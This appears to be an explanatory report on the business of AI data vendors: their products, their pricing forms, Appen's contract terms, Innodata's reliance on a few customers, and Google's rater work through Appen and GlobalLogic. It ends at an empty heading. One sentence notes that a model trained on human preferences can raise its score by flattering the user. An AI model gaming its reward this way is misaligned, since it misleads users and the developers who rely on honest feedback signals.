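# Business models of AI data vendors and their contracts with frontier labs

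## What AI labs buy from data vendors and how they pay for it

AI data vendors recruit and manage people to produce or check the data that AI developers use to train and test their models. Their largest customers are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The industry has many names for the people who label, compare, write and grade, including annotators, taskers and contributors. "Rater" covers all of these people, and an "expert" is a rater the vendor hired for professional knowledge, such as a doctor or a tax lawyer.

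There are no good statistics on the trade. In *Feeding the machine*, The Verge's December 2025 survey of the industry, investors and insiders roughly estimated that labs spent over $10 billion that year, with most of the money coming from about five companies. The contracts are mostly secret. Innodata and Appen are partial exceptions, because listed companies have to describe their customers and revenue in public filings. For the other vendors, the evidence comes from leaked documents, chief executives promoting their companies, anonymous insiders, and investor research that draws on all of these.

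A vendor's incentives depend on the unit the customer pays for, what the customer checks before paying, and how much of the vendor's revenue comes from a few customers. These incentives explain a good deal of how the vendor behaves. A lab rarely watches raters at work. It receives data and an invoice, so its control over the raters' work comes mostly from the terms of delivery and payment.

### From lab to vendor to rater

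A project usually starts with a weakness in a model, such as unsafe medical advice or missed edge cases in code review. These examples come from Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, a blog essay that is more useful for its description of the workflow than as evidence. The lab then turns the weakness into tasks that a person can do and describes what a good result looks like, though it sometimes leaves much of this work to the vendor.

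The lab sends the vendor instructions, often with answers from a model it has not yet released. The vendor finds suitable raters, tests and trains them, and gives them the tasks. The raters return their judgements to the vendor, whose staff check them, discard or correct some, and deliver the rest to the lab. The lab pays the vendor, which pays the raters and keeps the difference.

Two leaks in July 2025 revealed some of the instructions. According to Contrary Research, one document gave Surge AI's raters safety guidelines for chatbots on subjects such as medical advice and hate speech, and another listed websites to use or avoid when training Anthropic's model Claude. Confidentiality is so important in this business because a competitor could learn from such documents what a lab wants its next model to do.

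Raters may not know which lab, or even which vendor, they are working for. The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a rater, Katya, who wrote prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria for Mercor without knowing which lab the work was for. Surge recruits raters through its subsidiary Data Annotation, whose website does not mention Surge. Raters in either position can presumably ask only the vendor's staff, not the lab, about unclear instructions.

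Data vendors can also get workers through other companies. In early 2024, the vendor Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers to produce coding data for the labs. The engineers complained of missed pay, and Mercor's founder, Brendan Foody, decided to sell to the labs directly.

### The main vendors

Scale AI, founded in 2016, grew by organising very large numbers of people to label images for self-driving cars and later text for chatbots. Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. Surge AI, started in 2020 by the data scientist Edwin Chen with his own savings, sells closely checked data at high prices and reportedly took in $1.2 billion in 2024. Appen, an older Australian company, got 80% of its revenue from five technology firms and had lost 97% of its stock-market value by late 2025. Sama began in 2008 as a non-profit called Samasource and employs raters in East Africa. Invisible Technologies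 sells managed services, in which the vendor runs the whole project, from recruiting to quality control, and delivers finished data. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruiting firm and now supplies labs with professionals by the hour. It reached a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026, according to Riley (2026) in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*. Innodata, a New Jersey company on the Nasdaq exchange, is the best documented of the seven. Its *48% Full-Year Revenue Growth and Strong Q4 Results* reports revenue of $251.7 million for 2025.

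### What the vendors sell

The oldest product is the label, a short tag that a rater attaches to an existing item, such as a box around a stop sign in a photograph. Google's GoEmotions dataset, for example, contains Reddit comments that raters in India labelled by emotion. When Surge relabelled the dataset in 2022, its own people judged 30% of the original labels severely wrong. One sarcastic comment, "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite", had been labelled "love". The 30% figure deserves some caution because Surge makes its money selling better labels. But the McDonald's label is clearly wrong, and it shows that even a one-word tag can require a rater who knows the culture.

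Preference data records which of two or more model answers a rater judged better. Kim (2026), in *Mercor*, describes physicians who rank competing chains of diagnostic reasoning for the same case. The lab trains a second model on such rankings to predict what people will prefer, then uses it to score the main model's answers during training. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave ChatGPT its conversational manner. The signal is rather crude, because a model can raise its score with tricks such as complimenting the user.

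Labs also buy complete answers that people write from scratch. For example, a lawyer might write a full legal analysis in reply to a prompt, and the model learns to imitate it. This kind of training is called supervised fine-tuning. The whole answer has to be good, because the model will copy any faults too.

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to one particular prompt. In an example OpenAI published with a medical benchmark, a model answering a question about an unresponsive neighbour earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 further criteria. Once an expert has written the rubric, another model can use it to grade thousands of answers without any more human work. Raters told The Verge that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on a single rubric, and people in the industry said that labs order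 tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours of expert time, which partly explains the size of the labs' bills.

The newest large product is the training task inside a reinforcement-learning environment. An environment is a simulated workplace or program in which a model learns by trial and error while an automatic grader scores the result. In Kim's example, a simulated help desk, the vendor creates realistic tickets, customer histories and support articles, and the grader checks whether the model resolved each ticket accurately, quickly and within company policy. By August 2026 Surge was marketing environments as its biggest product. Chen told The Verge that labs also keep buying more of the older products.

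### Four forms of payment

Payment per label is the simplest arrangement. The customer pays a set price for each item delivered, however long it took to produce. A customer with no right to reject bad items has to buy replacements. Vendors still use per-item pricing for data much more expensive than image tags. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the boom in data companies, quotes several unnamed industry insiders who gave prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions in an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of office work.

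In hourly contracts with a mark-up, the vendor bills the customer for each hour worked at the rater's wage plus a percentage. Mercor's work for labs mostly follows this pattern. The customer pays more when work is slow, and also pays for rework unless the contract obliges the vendor to correct mistakes for free.

When a customer pays per accepted task, it owes the fee only after acceptance, its decision that the delivered work meets the order. The vendor bears the cost of slow work and rework, so it matters a lot who may reject a task, on what grounds and by when.

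The fourth form is a fixed project fee for a managed service. The customer buys a finished dataset at an agreed total price, and the vendor pays for any overrun. The customer still risks ordering the wrong thing, since changing the specification halfway through normally means a new price. Contrary Research reports that Surge charges per project, at 50% to ten times more than its competitors, but Surge publishes no prices and the basis for that range is unclear.

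Suppose a lab wants labels for 1,000 medical scans. The vendor expects each scan to take half an hour and pays its raters $40 an hour, for an expected cost of $20,000. With a 35% mark-up, it quotes $54 an hour, or the equivalent $27 a scan or $27,000 for the job. Each cell below shows what the lab pays, followed by what the vendor has left after paying raters.

| Form of payment | Everything goes to plan | Each scan takes 45 minutes | 200 scans need doing twice |
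|---|---|---|---|
| Per label, no right to reject | $27,000 / $7,000 | $27,000 / –$3,000 | $32,400 / $8,400 |
| Per hour with a mark-up | $27,000 / $7,000 | $40,500 / $10,500 | $32,400 / $8,400 |
| Per accepted task | $27,000 / $7,000 | $27,000 / –$3,000 | $27,000 / $3,000 |
| Fixed project fee | $27,000 / $7,000 | $27,000 / –$3,000 | $27,000 / $3,000 |

All of this assumes that the vendor pays its raters by the hour. If it pays them $20 a scan instead, the raters bear the loss when scans take longer than expected. A scan that takes 45 minutes earns them $26.67 an hour instead of the $40 they expected. The vendor can also pass on the cost of rework by making raters correct rejected scans without pay. So the raters' incentives depend on their terms with the vendor, not just on the vendor's contract with the lab.

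Vendors mix these forms. Innodata states in the revenue note to its 2025 accounts that its main segment earns revenue mostly based on the quantity it delivers or the resources it uses. Some agreements are on a time-and-materials basis, under which it bills for hours and expenses, and it describes fixed fees as "not significant". Innodata does not separate quantity-based from resource-based revenue, so the filing does not show which is larger.

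### What the vendor keeps

A vendor's gross revenue is everything its customers pay, and its gross margin is the share left after it pays the raters. On the scans, if all goes to plan, gross revenue is $27,000 and the raters get $20,000, so the gross margin is $7,000 / $27,000, or about 26%. The vendor still has to pay for its own staff, recruiting, software and lawyers out of that $7,000.

A 35% mark-up on raters' pay gives a gross margin of about 26%, because a mark-up of *m* gives a margin of *m* / (1 + *m*). People in the industry mix up mark-ups and margins. Kim reports average pay of $85 an hour at Mercor and describes the vendor's cut as "approximately 35%", calling it a mark-up on pay in one passage and a take rate, which is a share of what the customer pays, in another. With a 35% mark-up, the customer would pay $114.75 an hour and Mercor would keep $29.75, while with a 35% take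 rate, the customer would pay $130.77 and Mercor would keep $45.77.

Published figures for the size of these companies need the same care. Contrary Research puts Mercor's gross annualized revenue at $2 billion in mid-2026 and that of Handshake, a student recruiting platform that now also sells data, at $1 billion. Both figures scale up revenue from a recent short period to a full year, without subtracting raters' pay.

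### How a lab picks a vendor

A lab usually starts with a small paid order, or pilot. It gives similar tasks to two or more vendors and compares the samples they return. It then reviews the vendors' security and places larger orders with those that did well. Labs do not publish vendors' scores, and the public evidence for these steps comes mainly from vendors. In its *Form 10-K* for 2025, an annual report to the US securities regulator, Innodata lists demonstrations, prototypes, price estimates and replies to requests for proposals among its sales work. It says a first engagement often covers one dataset or one use and grows from there.

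Some large contracts start less formally. Surge pitches to the researchers who will use the data, hoping they will see its quality and defend its price. Surge's business with Google began with an unplanned two-hour call with one researcher and grew to more than $100 million a year.

Labs review a vendor's security because the vendor and its raters see unreleased models and the lab's plans for them. Innodata says its facilities in Asia and New Jersey are certified under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Mercor requires raters to pass identity and background checks and sign a confidentiality agreement before they can log hours. After a breach at Mercor in March 2026, several contracts quickly moved to its rivals, according to Contrary Research.

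Once a vendor has passed, the two sides normally sign a master services agreement, which sets the general terms. Each project then gets its own statement of work with a scope, price and duration. According to *Feeding the machine*, every AI developer buys from several vendors, and Contrary Research describes labs shifting volume towards whichever one delivers the best data.

Vendors depend on labs more than labs depend on any one vendor. A lab can move its orders to other vendors within weeks or months, but few vendors could replace a lab as a customer. Client concentration, the share of revenue that comes from a vendor's largest customers, is high at both Innodata and Mercor. One customer supplied about 58% of Innodata's revenue in 2025, or about $146 million, up from 48% the year before. Makers of foundation models, the large general models that frontier labs train, accounted for about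 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

### How customers measure the work

A contract or project plan may turn any of the usual measures into a service-level target, a measurable promise such as 5,000 items a day or 95% correct. Volume and speed are the easiest to count because the software that assigns tasks records both. These measures directly affect raters, who often don't know the formula. Longreads quotes the journalist Josh Dzieza on the need to satisfy each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

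Quality is harder to measure. Vendors commonly give the same item to several raters and count how often they agree, but this overstates how reliable the raters are because some agreement is luck. Suppose two raters each compare 100 pairs of answers and choose the same winner in 80. If both had picked at random, they would still have agreed on about 50. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. Even a high kappa shows only that raters are consistent, since raters who all miss the sarcasm in a Reddit comment can still agree on the wrong answer.

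Gold items, which are tasks with a known answer, measure correctness more directly. The vendor mixes them in with ordinary tasks so that raters can't tell which ones are tests. Surge uses hidden quizzes like these alongside manual review. Gold items cost money because the vendor pays for the work and gets no new data from it, and a small number of them gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. A rater who gets 45 of 50 right has scored 90%, but their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from the low 80s to the high 90s. The right answer is also harder to establish for some tasks than others. Labeling a stop sign is easy, but for a legal memo the vendor has to pay another expert to decide what counts as right, and possibly a third if the first two disagree.

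Buteau argues that customers should combine these measures and compare vendors by the cost of each accepted result, since a rater at $40 an hour whose work is accepted immediately may be cheaper than one at $12 whose work needs review and repair. The essay offers no data for this, but the claim is plausible. For example, a $40 rater who completes two accepted tasks an hour costs $20 per task, while a $12 rater who completes one every two hours costs $24 per task before the cost of review.

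The most direct test of purchased data is ablation, in which the lab's researchers train one version of a model with the data and one without, then compare the results. 虎嗅网 reports that model developers have begun to do this and to calculate the return on their spending, and that some have blacklisted suppliers after finding their data in disorder. Ablation measures what the lab wants to know, which is whether the data improves the model. But it uses expensive computing time and evaluates only the batch as a whole, so the vendor still needs agreement scores and gold items to find out which raters caused problems.

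## What the contracts say: Appen's standard agreement and Innodata's filings

When a lab finds faults in a batch of data, its contract determines whether it can demand corrections, hold back payment or claim damages. The best public evidence on these terms comes from two vendors. Appen's *Master Services Agreement* (2021), a blank contract on a UK government purchasing site, contains the full terms Appen offered customers. Innodata's *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026) only summarises the company's usual terms, but it describes agreements that customers signed.

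Appen's document is the vendor's unsigned opening draft, with the customer's name and the date left blank. A customer the size of Google or Meta could negotiate most of the clauses or insist on its own form. One clause commits the customer to supplying an executive's quote for a press release, and a secretive lab seems very unlikely to agree to that. The draft dates from September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and its examples of finished work are annotations, transcriptions and relevance rankings. It is still useful because it shows which risks a large vendor tries to leave with its customers.

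### Placing and changing an order

The master agreement leaves prices, quantities and deadlines to a statement of work for each project, which also lists the "deliverables", the finished items Appen will hand over. Appen can therefore use the same agreement for work it sells per label, per hour or at a fixed price. The customer does not promise to order any minimum amount.

The agreement has no service-level targets either. Appen makes no measurable promise about accuracy unless the statement of work includes a figure, such as 95% correct. If a statement of work conflicts with the master agreement, the master agreement takes precedence, and terms printed on the customer's purchase orders have no effect. To get a longer review period or a stronger warranty, the customer needs a signed amendment that refers to the master agreement and makes clear that it changes that agreement.

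Changes to a project need a written request. Appen then estimates the extra cost and delay, and its raters continue under the existing order until both sides agree in writing. If a lab notices that its instructions lead raters to prefer long-winded answers, it keeps buying comparisons it knows are skewed until it agrees a price for the correction. The clause reasonably protects Appen from doing extra work unpaid when customers change their minds. But it also gives the vendor little financial reason to point out a flaw in the instructions before work starts, since it earns nothing for doing so and can earn extra revenue from correcting the flaw later.

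### Five business days to object

When a delivery is subject to acceptance, the customer has five business days after receiving it to review the work and request revisions in writing, with reasons in reasonable detail. The work counts as accepted if Appen receives no such request in time, or if the customer makes "productive use" of it, a phrase the agreement does not define.

Five days is long enough to find missing items, files in the wrong format or a fault that affects a tenth of the answers, but rarer faults are easy to miss. If one item in 200 is badly wrong and the lab checks 200 items at random, it has about a 37% chance (0.995^200) of seeing none of the bad ones. In an order of 100,000 items, 500 bad ones would then go into training.

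Five days is probably too short to run an ablation. The "productive use" rule makes this worse, because Appen could argue that training even a test model on the data counts as accepting it. A lab that wants to judge data by its effect on a model would have to negotiate a longer review period and an exception for testing.

The master agreement does not make payment conditional on acceptance. The customer pays the fees set in the statement of work, may not withhold or offset amounts that are due, and owes up to 1.5% a month on late payments. Once a bill is 30 days overdue, Appen can suspend work or hold back deliverables with at least ten days' notice. A lab that wants to pay only for accepted tasks therefore has to put that condition in the statement of work.

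These terms give the vendor good reason to fix anything a customer would notice in the first week, but much less reason to look for faults that only show up after training. The requirement for detailed reasons has a similar effect. It protects the vendor from vague complaints, but it also makes specific faults much easier to raise than a general sense that the answers are shallow.

### Ninety days of warranty

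Appen remains responsible for its work after the customer accepts it. For 90 days after performing a service, Appen guarantees that it performed the service in line with generally accepted industry standards. The customer must report a breach in writing within that period. Appen then has to redo the work, and it refunds the fees for the defective part only if it can't redo it. The customer has no other remedy for poor work.

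This promise covers how Appen works but gives the lab little assurance about the data. Appen expressly declines to guarantee accuracy or freedom from errors. Suppose raters follow the lab's instructions, agree with one another and pass their gold items, but still tend to choose the longer of two answers. The lab's model would then learn to write needlessly long answers. Appen could reply that its raters worked to the same standard as other vendors' raters, and it might well be right. For newer products such as rubrics, it isn't clear that a generally accepted standard exists.

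The 90-day warranty also starts when Appen does the work, so a lab that stores a dataset for four months before training on it has no warranty left by the time it sees the results.

The remedy limits how much a vendor can profitably spend to avoid mistakes. Suppose the raters in the earlier example get 200 of the 1,000 medical scans wrong. Redoing them would cost $4,000 in raters' pay, while an extra check to prevent the errors would cost $2,000. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the customer notices and complains, the expected cost of leaving the errors in is $1,000, so the check loses money.

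If a complaint would also lose the vendor its next order, at a cost of another $7,000, the expected cost becomes 0.25 × ($4,000 + $7,000), or $2,750, and the check is worth paying for. These numbers are invented, but I think the prospect of repeat business can often give a vendor a stronger reason to check its work than the warranty does.

### A cap on damages

Bad data can cost a lab far more than the lab paid for it, and Appen's draft leaves nearly all of that extra cost with the customer. Neither side is liable for indirect losses, such as lost profits, data or business. For everything else, each side's total liability is capped at what the customer paid under the relevant statement of work in the 12 months before the claim. The cap doesn't apply to the customer's duty to pay its bills.

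Suppose a lab pays Appen $500,000 for a dataset and spends $5 million on computing to train a model on it, but the data ruins the model. The cap alone would limit the lab's recovery to $500,000. The lab would probably get less, because Appen could call the wasted computing an indirect loss and point out that the warranty allows only repeat work or a refund.

The cap covers all kinds of liability, with no exception for breaches of confidentiality. If answers from an unreleased model leaked early in a project, when the customer had paid only $20,000 under that order, Appen would owe at most $20,000. A customer that splits its work into many small orders gets a small cap on each. Appen promises to defend customers against claims that its work infringes US intellectual property, which matters if a rater copies a textbook answer, but that promise appears to fall under the same cap.

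Appen states in the agreement that its prices reflect this division of risk. That is a reasonable argument for some cap, since a vendor that earns $7,000 on a job can't insure a multimillion-dollar training run. But under the cap, legal exposure gives the vendor little reason to spend heavily on security or on preventing rare errors. A vendor that spends heavily on either is probably protecting its reputation and future orders.

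### Who owns the data and who may learn from it

The statement of work should label each deliverable as "assigned" or "licensed". If the statement is ambiguous, the deliverable counts as licensed, and Appen or its supplier owns it. The customer may use licensed data only within its own group of companies. Appen can revoke that permission if the customer breaches the licence, or if someone alleges a breach. The agreement has no terms on what happens to a model already trained on the data.

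The customer owns the copyright in assigned deliverables, but Appen keeps a permanent licence to reproduce them, distribute them and make new works from them. Appen could therefore reuse parts of a dataset that one customer paid for, provided it meets its duty of confidentiality. This gives Appen a reason to prefer generic data, which it can use again, over data that suits only one customer's model.

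The terms on the customer's own material are probably the hardest for a frontier lab to accept. In preference data, for example, the prompts and the model's answers are "customer data" if the lab supplied them. The agreement lets Appen use customer data to do the job and to improve its services and its internal research and development. Appen could study one lab's instructions and model answers to improve how it trains its raters, then use that training on another lab's project.

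The confidentiality clause does not stop this. It restricts who may see a customer's information, but lets Appen use it for "development, diagnostic and corrective purposes" within those limits. Appen also reserves the right to provide similar services to the customer's direct competitors. These terms don't let Appen hand one lab's secrets to another, but a rater or manager who has learned what one lab wants from its next model can't easily forget it when working for a rival.

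Innodata's annual report describes a narrower arrangement. Unless a contract provides otherwise, customers generally own their data, their models and the deliverables made specifically for them. Innodata keeps its methods and any general improvements to them, and may reuse its know-how across customers. The report does not describe a general right for Innodata to use customers' data for its own research.

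The customer may end the agreement if one of its direct competitors acquires Appen or gains control of it. Elsewhere, the draft defines control as more than 50% of the votes. Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI made other labs worry about their secrets, but under that definition, a similar purchase of Appen might not give a customer the right to end the agreement.

### Ending the relationship

Appen's master agreement runs until one side ends it. Apart from the competitor clause, either side can end it only if the other becomes insolvent or commits a serious breach and fails to correct it within 30 days of written notice. The customer must pay for work up to the end date and has no right to cancel just because the data has stopped being useful. But a customer can finish its current orders and place no more, so the termination clause mainly protects work that Appen has already started.

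Innodata's customers can leave much more easily. According to its annual report, they can generally terminate on 30 to 90 days' notice, and sometimes sooner for project work. Their agreements generally don't oblige them to buy anything in future periods. Large customers may also ask for discounts beyond the agreed ones, or for changes to key terms as a condition of staying. These statements come from a list of risks meant to warn investors about what could happen, so they don't show how often customers do these things, but the notice periods and the lack of a duty to buy describe the usual contracts. Appen also faces the risk of losing customers, and it lost Google's business in 2024.

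Short notice is a particular problem for a vendor with a large permanent staff. Innodata had 10,107 employees at the end of 2025, nearly all of them full-time, and most of its costs for staff and offices are fixed before a quarter begins. When a project ends, Innodata has to find other work for the people on it, keep paying them while they wait, or dismiss them. A vendor that uses freelancers can pass more of this risk on to them.

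### How Innodata earns its revenue

In its main segment, Innodata charges mostly by quantity or by resources used. It records the revenue for the period in which it does the work and meets the performance conditions in the agreement. Innodata does not describe these conditions, which could include acceptance by the customer. On the few fixed-fee projects, it records revenue in proportion to the work done or when it reaches agreed milestones.

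Innodata records some of this revenue before it bills the customer, and includes the unbilled work in its accounts receivable, the money that customers owe it. At the end of 2025, one customer owed $29.2 million, or 63% of the total. This was probably also Innodata's largest customer by revenue, in which case it owed about ten weeks' worth of its average purchases that year. A dispute over quality with such a customer could therefore threaten payment for past work as well as future orders.

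Payment by quantity and payment by resources both reward volume. Innodata's growth in 2025 came mostly from more work, and that work took more people. Revenue rose 48% and direct operating costs rose 47%. Labour accounted for $42.5 million of the $48.8 million increase in those costs. The company's gross margin hardly moved, from 39% to 40%. (Innodata subtracts office, software and other direct costs as well as labour, so this margin isn't comparable with the 26% in the scan example.)

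Innodata has a reason to make raters work faster when it charges by quantity, because slow work cuts its profit. On resource-based work, it has a reason to keep them busy instead. The company warns that it could lose money if it underestimates a project's cost or complexity, and that customers expect volume discounts.

Innodata has also become harder to analyse. Through 2025 it reported separate results for its data, medical-records and public-relations software businesses, but it now reports all three as one segment, according to its *Revenue Up 54% Year-Over-Year, Beats Consensus by 18%* (2026). The data business supplied about 88% of revenue in 2025, at a gross margin of 39%.

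### From one large customer to two

The table shows the share of Innodata's revenue from its two largest customers. The annual figures come from its annual report and the quarterly ones from EconoTimes' *Innodata Shares Drop More Than 25% After India Job-Cut Reports* (2026).

| Period | Largest customer | Second-largest customer |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 48% | Under 10% |
| 2025 | 58% | Under 10% |
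| April to June 2026 | About 37% | About 34% |

Innodata became more dependent on one customer in 2025. That customer's spending rose by about $64 million, which was roughly four-fifths of the company's revenue growth. Revenue from all other customers rose by about 19%.

In 2026, losing its largest customer would cost Innodata a smaller share of its revenue than before, because the company had come to depend heavily on a second customer as well. But the top two together supplied about 71% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from less than 68% in 2025.

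A customer can stay and still end a lot of work. In Innodata's *INOD Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), management said that projects worth about $20 million a year with its largest customer ended in early 2026. They supplied data for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Management said Innodata more than made up for the loss with new post-training projects for the same customer and larger projects for pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of material.

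In mid-October 2026, the same long-standing customer ended a programme, cutting Innodata's expected fourth-quarter revenue by about $12 million. *What Innodata (INOD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Kearing, 2026) reports that chief executive Rahul Singhal expected other programmes at that customer to replace the revenue by the first quarter of 2027, though Innodata was still in talks about several of them.

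Raters seem to have been affected sooner. On October 27, Innodata's shares fell by more than 25% after employees reported close to 550 job cuts in India. EconoTimes reported that one employee received notice that the job would end on October 26 because of a "ramp-down of the business assignment". The company had not confirmed the number of cuts, and the notice did not name the customer. The timing fits the programme that ended in mid-October but does not prove a connection. Singhal said that Innodata can sometimes move workers to other projects, depending on their skills and on when other customers need them.

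The newer customer grew from under 5% of revenue a year earlier to become Innodata's largest in the third quarter. It signed a $29 million pre-training programme during that quarter and another worth about $18 million early in the next. Innodata's third-quarter revenue was $95.6 million, up 53% on the year before, and it raised its full-year forecast. Kearing also reports that Innodata sometimes accepts lower-margin work to build skills or support future growth, which makes sense because its next large customer may start with a small order.

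A vendor in this position has strong reasons to please the people who decide on the next programme. This can improve the data, since Innodata might correct errors that no warranty covers if a thin margin on one project matters less than losing a third of its revenue. It can also make staff reluctant to tell a customer that its instructions are poor or its deadline is too short. If the customer's managers mostly watch delivery dates, the vendor will mostly try to meet them. The filings show how much Innodata depends on its largest customers, but not what those customers measure.

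### What labs' own terms might look like

Innodata does not name its largest customers, so it isn't clear which are frontier labs. Its annual report says that some customers audit its controls or ask for certifications, particularly when it handles their data. The report does not disclose prices, accuracy targets or penalties in individual contracts.

The main unknowns about frontier labs' contracts are how long labs have to reject work, what error rate they allow and whether they pay for rejected items. Other unknowns are whether late delivery reduces the price, whether labs can inspect raters' work and pay, and whether the vendor faces unlimited damages for a leak. Labs probably demand stricter confidentiality than Appen's draft offers, and tighter limits on reuse of their data, because they value secrecy highly and have the bargaining power to get it. Whether they also demand stronger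 promises about quality is harder to guess. Those promises would probably be in the statements of work, which change from project to project, so even a leaked master agreement might not contain them.

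## Appen and GlobalLogic: rating work for Google

Google's contracts with its rating vendors are secret, and neither side has published the unit of payment. The evidence comes from raters, instructions they showed to journalists, Google's replies, and Appen's announcements to the Australian stock exchange. It includes plenty of detail about working conditions and what Appen lost when Google left, but little about what Google checked before it paid.

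### From search results to chatbot answers

Search companies used raters long before chatbots. A search rater judges how well a result answers a query. Google bought this work from outside firms, including Appen and Telus. In January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, raters on Google projects also began receiving answers written by AI. Google was then preparing its chatbot Bard, which it later renamed Gemini.

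Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported for Bloomberg on six of these raters and their instructions. One Appen rater had to compare two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and score them for helpfulness and relevance. The instructions listed six points to consider, including how specific, current and coherent an answer was. At the consulting firm Accenture, workers wrote example answers, such as a poem about dragons in the style of Shakespeare. People familiar with that project said workers were meant to submit as many answers as possible each day.

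Google has since used other vendors for similar work, including GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi that supplies raters for Gemini. A person who had been working with GlobalLogic's raters estimated that Google has up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors (The Nation, 2025). Google does not publish a figure.

Raters told Alba that they never heard from Google directly about the AI work. Instructions came through their employer, and they could reply to Google only through a comment box on each task. They did not know which model had written the answers or what happened to their scores.

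### Three minutes to check an answer

Some tasks had a deadline of three minutes. Reading two 250-word answers takes about two minutes at a normal speed, which leaves a minute to look something up, compare the answers and enter the scores. That may be enough for a question about a film, but one example in the instructions was about the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Raters on such tasks had no medical training.

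The guidelines told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and said raters didn't need to do a rigorous fact check when judging helpfulness. In one example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines called a minor error. Alex Hanna, a former AI ethicist at Google, objected that a chatbot that gets such facts wrong will look reliable when it isn't.

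Google's rule is defensible for that question, since few readers would care about the date. But if Appen built a gold item from the *Moonwalker* example, a rater who marked the answer down heavily for the wrong date would fail it. Appen's quality score would then measure how well raters followed Google's instructions, and raters could score perfectly while approving answers with many factual errors.

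Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the speed of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He also said an automated system flagged raters who took too long. Google disputed this and added that Appen was responsible for all performance reviews. Appen did not reply to Bloomberg, so it may have run a system Google did not know about. It is also unclear whether Google or Appen set each deadline.

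Either Appen or Google would have had a financial reason to keep the deadlines short. At $14 an hour, the lowest rate Alba reports, three minutes of a rater's time cost 70 cents and ten minutes cost $2.33. Over a million ratings, allowing ten minutes instead of three would add about $1.6 million in pay. Appen would bear that cost if Google paid it per rating, and Google would if it paid by the hour.

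Google also said that some of the raters who worried about accuracy may have been working on tone or presentation, which don't require a fact check, and that ratings do not directly change what its models write and are only one of several ways it improves accuracy. Both points are reasonable, and a rater who can't see where the scores go can't refute them. But neither point explains why the instructions used a drug dose as an example, or why they included looking for inaccurate information at all.

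### The end of skipping

Until December 2024, Google's guidelines told GlobalLogic's raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on internal guidance seen by TechCrunch, the new version read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

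Raters with no scientific background could previously skip a question about a rare heart condition, but a new rule required them to score the answer. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* says that GlobalLogic announced the change as coming from Google, which makes it one of the few documented cases of a customer's rule reaching raters through a vendor.

One rater questioned the change, having thought the point of skipping was to give the task to "someone better". Google said that raters judge style and format as well as content, and that their ratings, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson said the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood.

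The rule is defensible because a person who knows nothing about cardiology can still see that an answer is badly organised or ignores half the question. If raters skip every technical prompt, Google gets no such ratings for technical answers. Some raters may also have skipped tasks just because they were long or dull, although neither company has said so.

The weakness is that raters don't always know which parts they understand. A clear, confident explanation of a heart condition may seem easy to follow and still be wrong. Collecting more ratings reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't correct mistakes that most raters share and can make the wrong answer look more certain. If 60% of non-specialists prefer the smoother of two answers even though it recommends the wrong treatment, a single rater picks the wrong answer 60% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 such raters picks it about 98%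 of the time.

The effect of the new rule therefore depends largely on how Google uses the notes, which it has not disclosed. If Google uses scores from raters who say they lack expertise only to judge style, the rule does little harm. If it combines all the scores into one number, the rule adds uninformed opinions on the subjects where they do the most damage.

GlobalLogic has little reason to object, because a completed task counts towards volume even if the rater didn't understand it. A skipped task uses a few seconds of paid time and produces nothing to deliver. Sending the cardiology question to a doctor would probably cost several times as much, and GlobalLogic would need Google's agreement to charge for it.

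### Raters who complained

Raters are usually the first to see that an instruction produces bad data, so it matters whether they can say so safely. The record at Google's vendors is not encouraging. In June 2023, Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five colleagues "due to business conditions", shortly after emailing them offers of bonuses for longer hours. The six complained to the US National Labor Relations Board that Appen had fired them for organising, and Appen reinstated them within the month. Google said the matter was between the workers and Appen.

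Fortune (2025) reports a similar dispute at GlobalLogic, where a complaint filed in February 2025 accused the company of illegally silencing raters who discussed their pay. A team leader named Levario had circulated a union survey about pay, benefits and working conditions, and GlobalLogic then introduced a new policy on its "social spaces". In August 2025, Google's contractors laid off more than 200 raters without warning, most of them at GlobalLogic. Many of those laid off linked the layoffs to their complaints about pay, job security and conditions, while some feared that they had trained the systems that replaced them (Goreja, 2025, summarising a report in WIRED), but neither explanation has been publicly proven.

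By 2026 Google was also using Uber, which had started to supply workers for AI training. For *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, Bitter (2026) interviewed four of these workers, three of whom had worked on Google projects, including one that adds AI replies to search. They earned more per hour than in similar previous jobs, but described chaotic schedules and unexplained dismissals. Four people can't represent the workforce, but their complaints resemble those at Appen three years earlier. There is no public sign that Google has withdrawn the no-skip rule.

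### How five customers came to supply 80% of revenue

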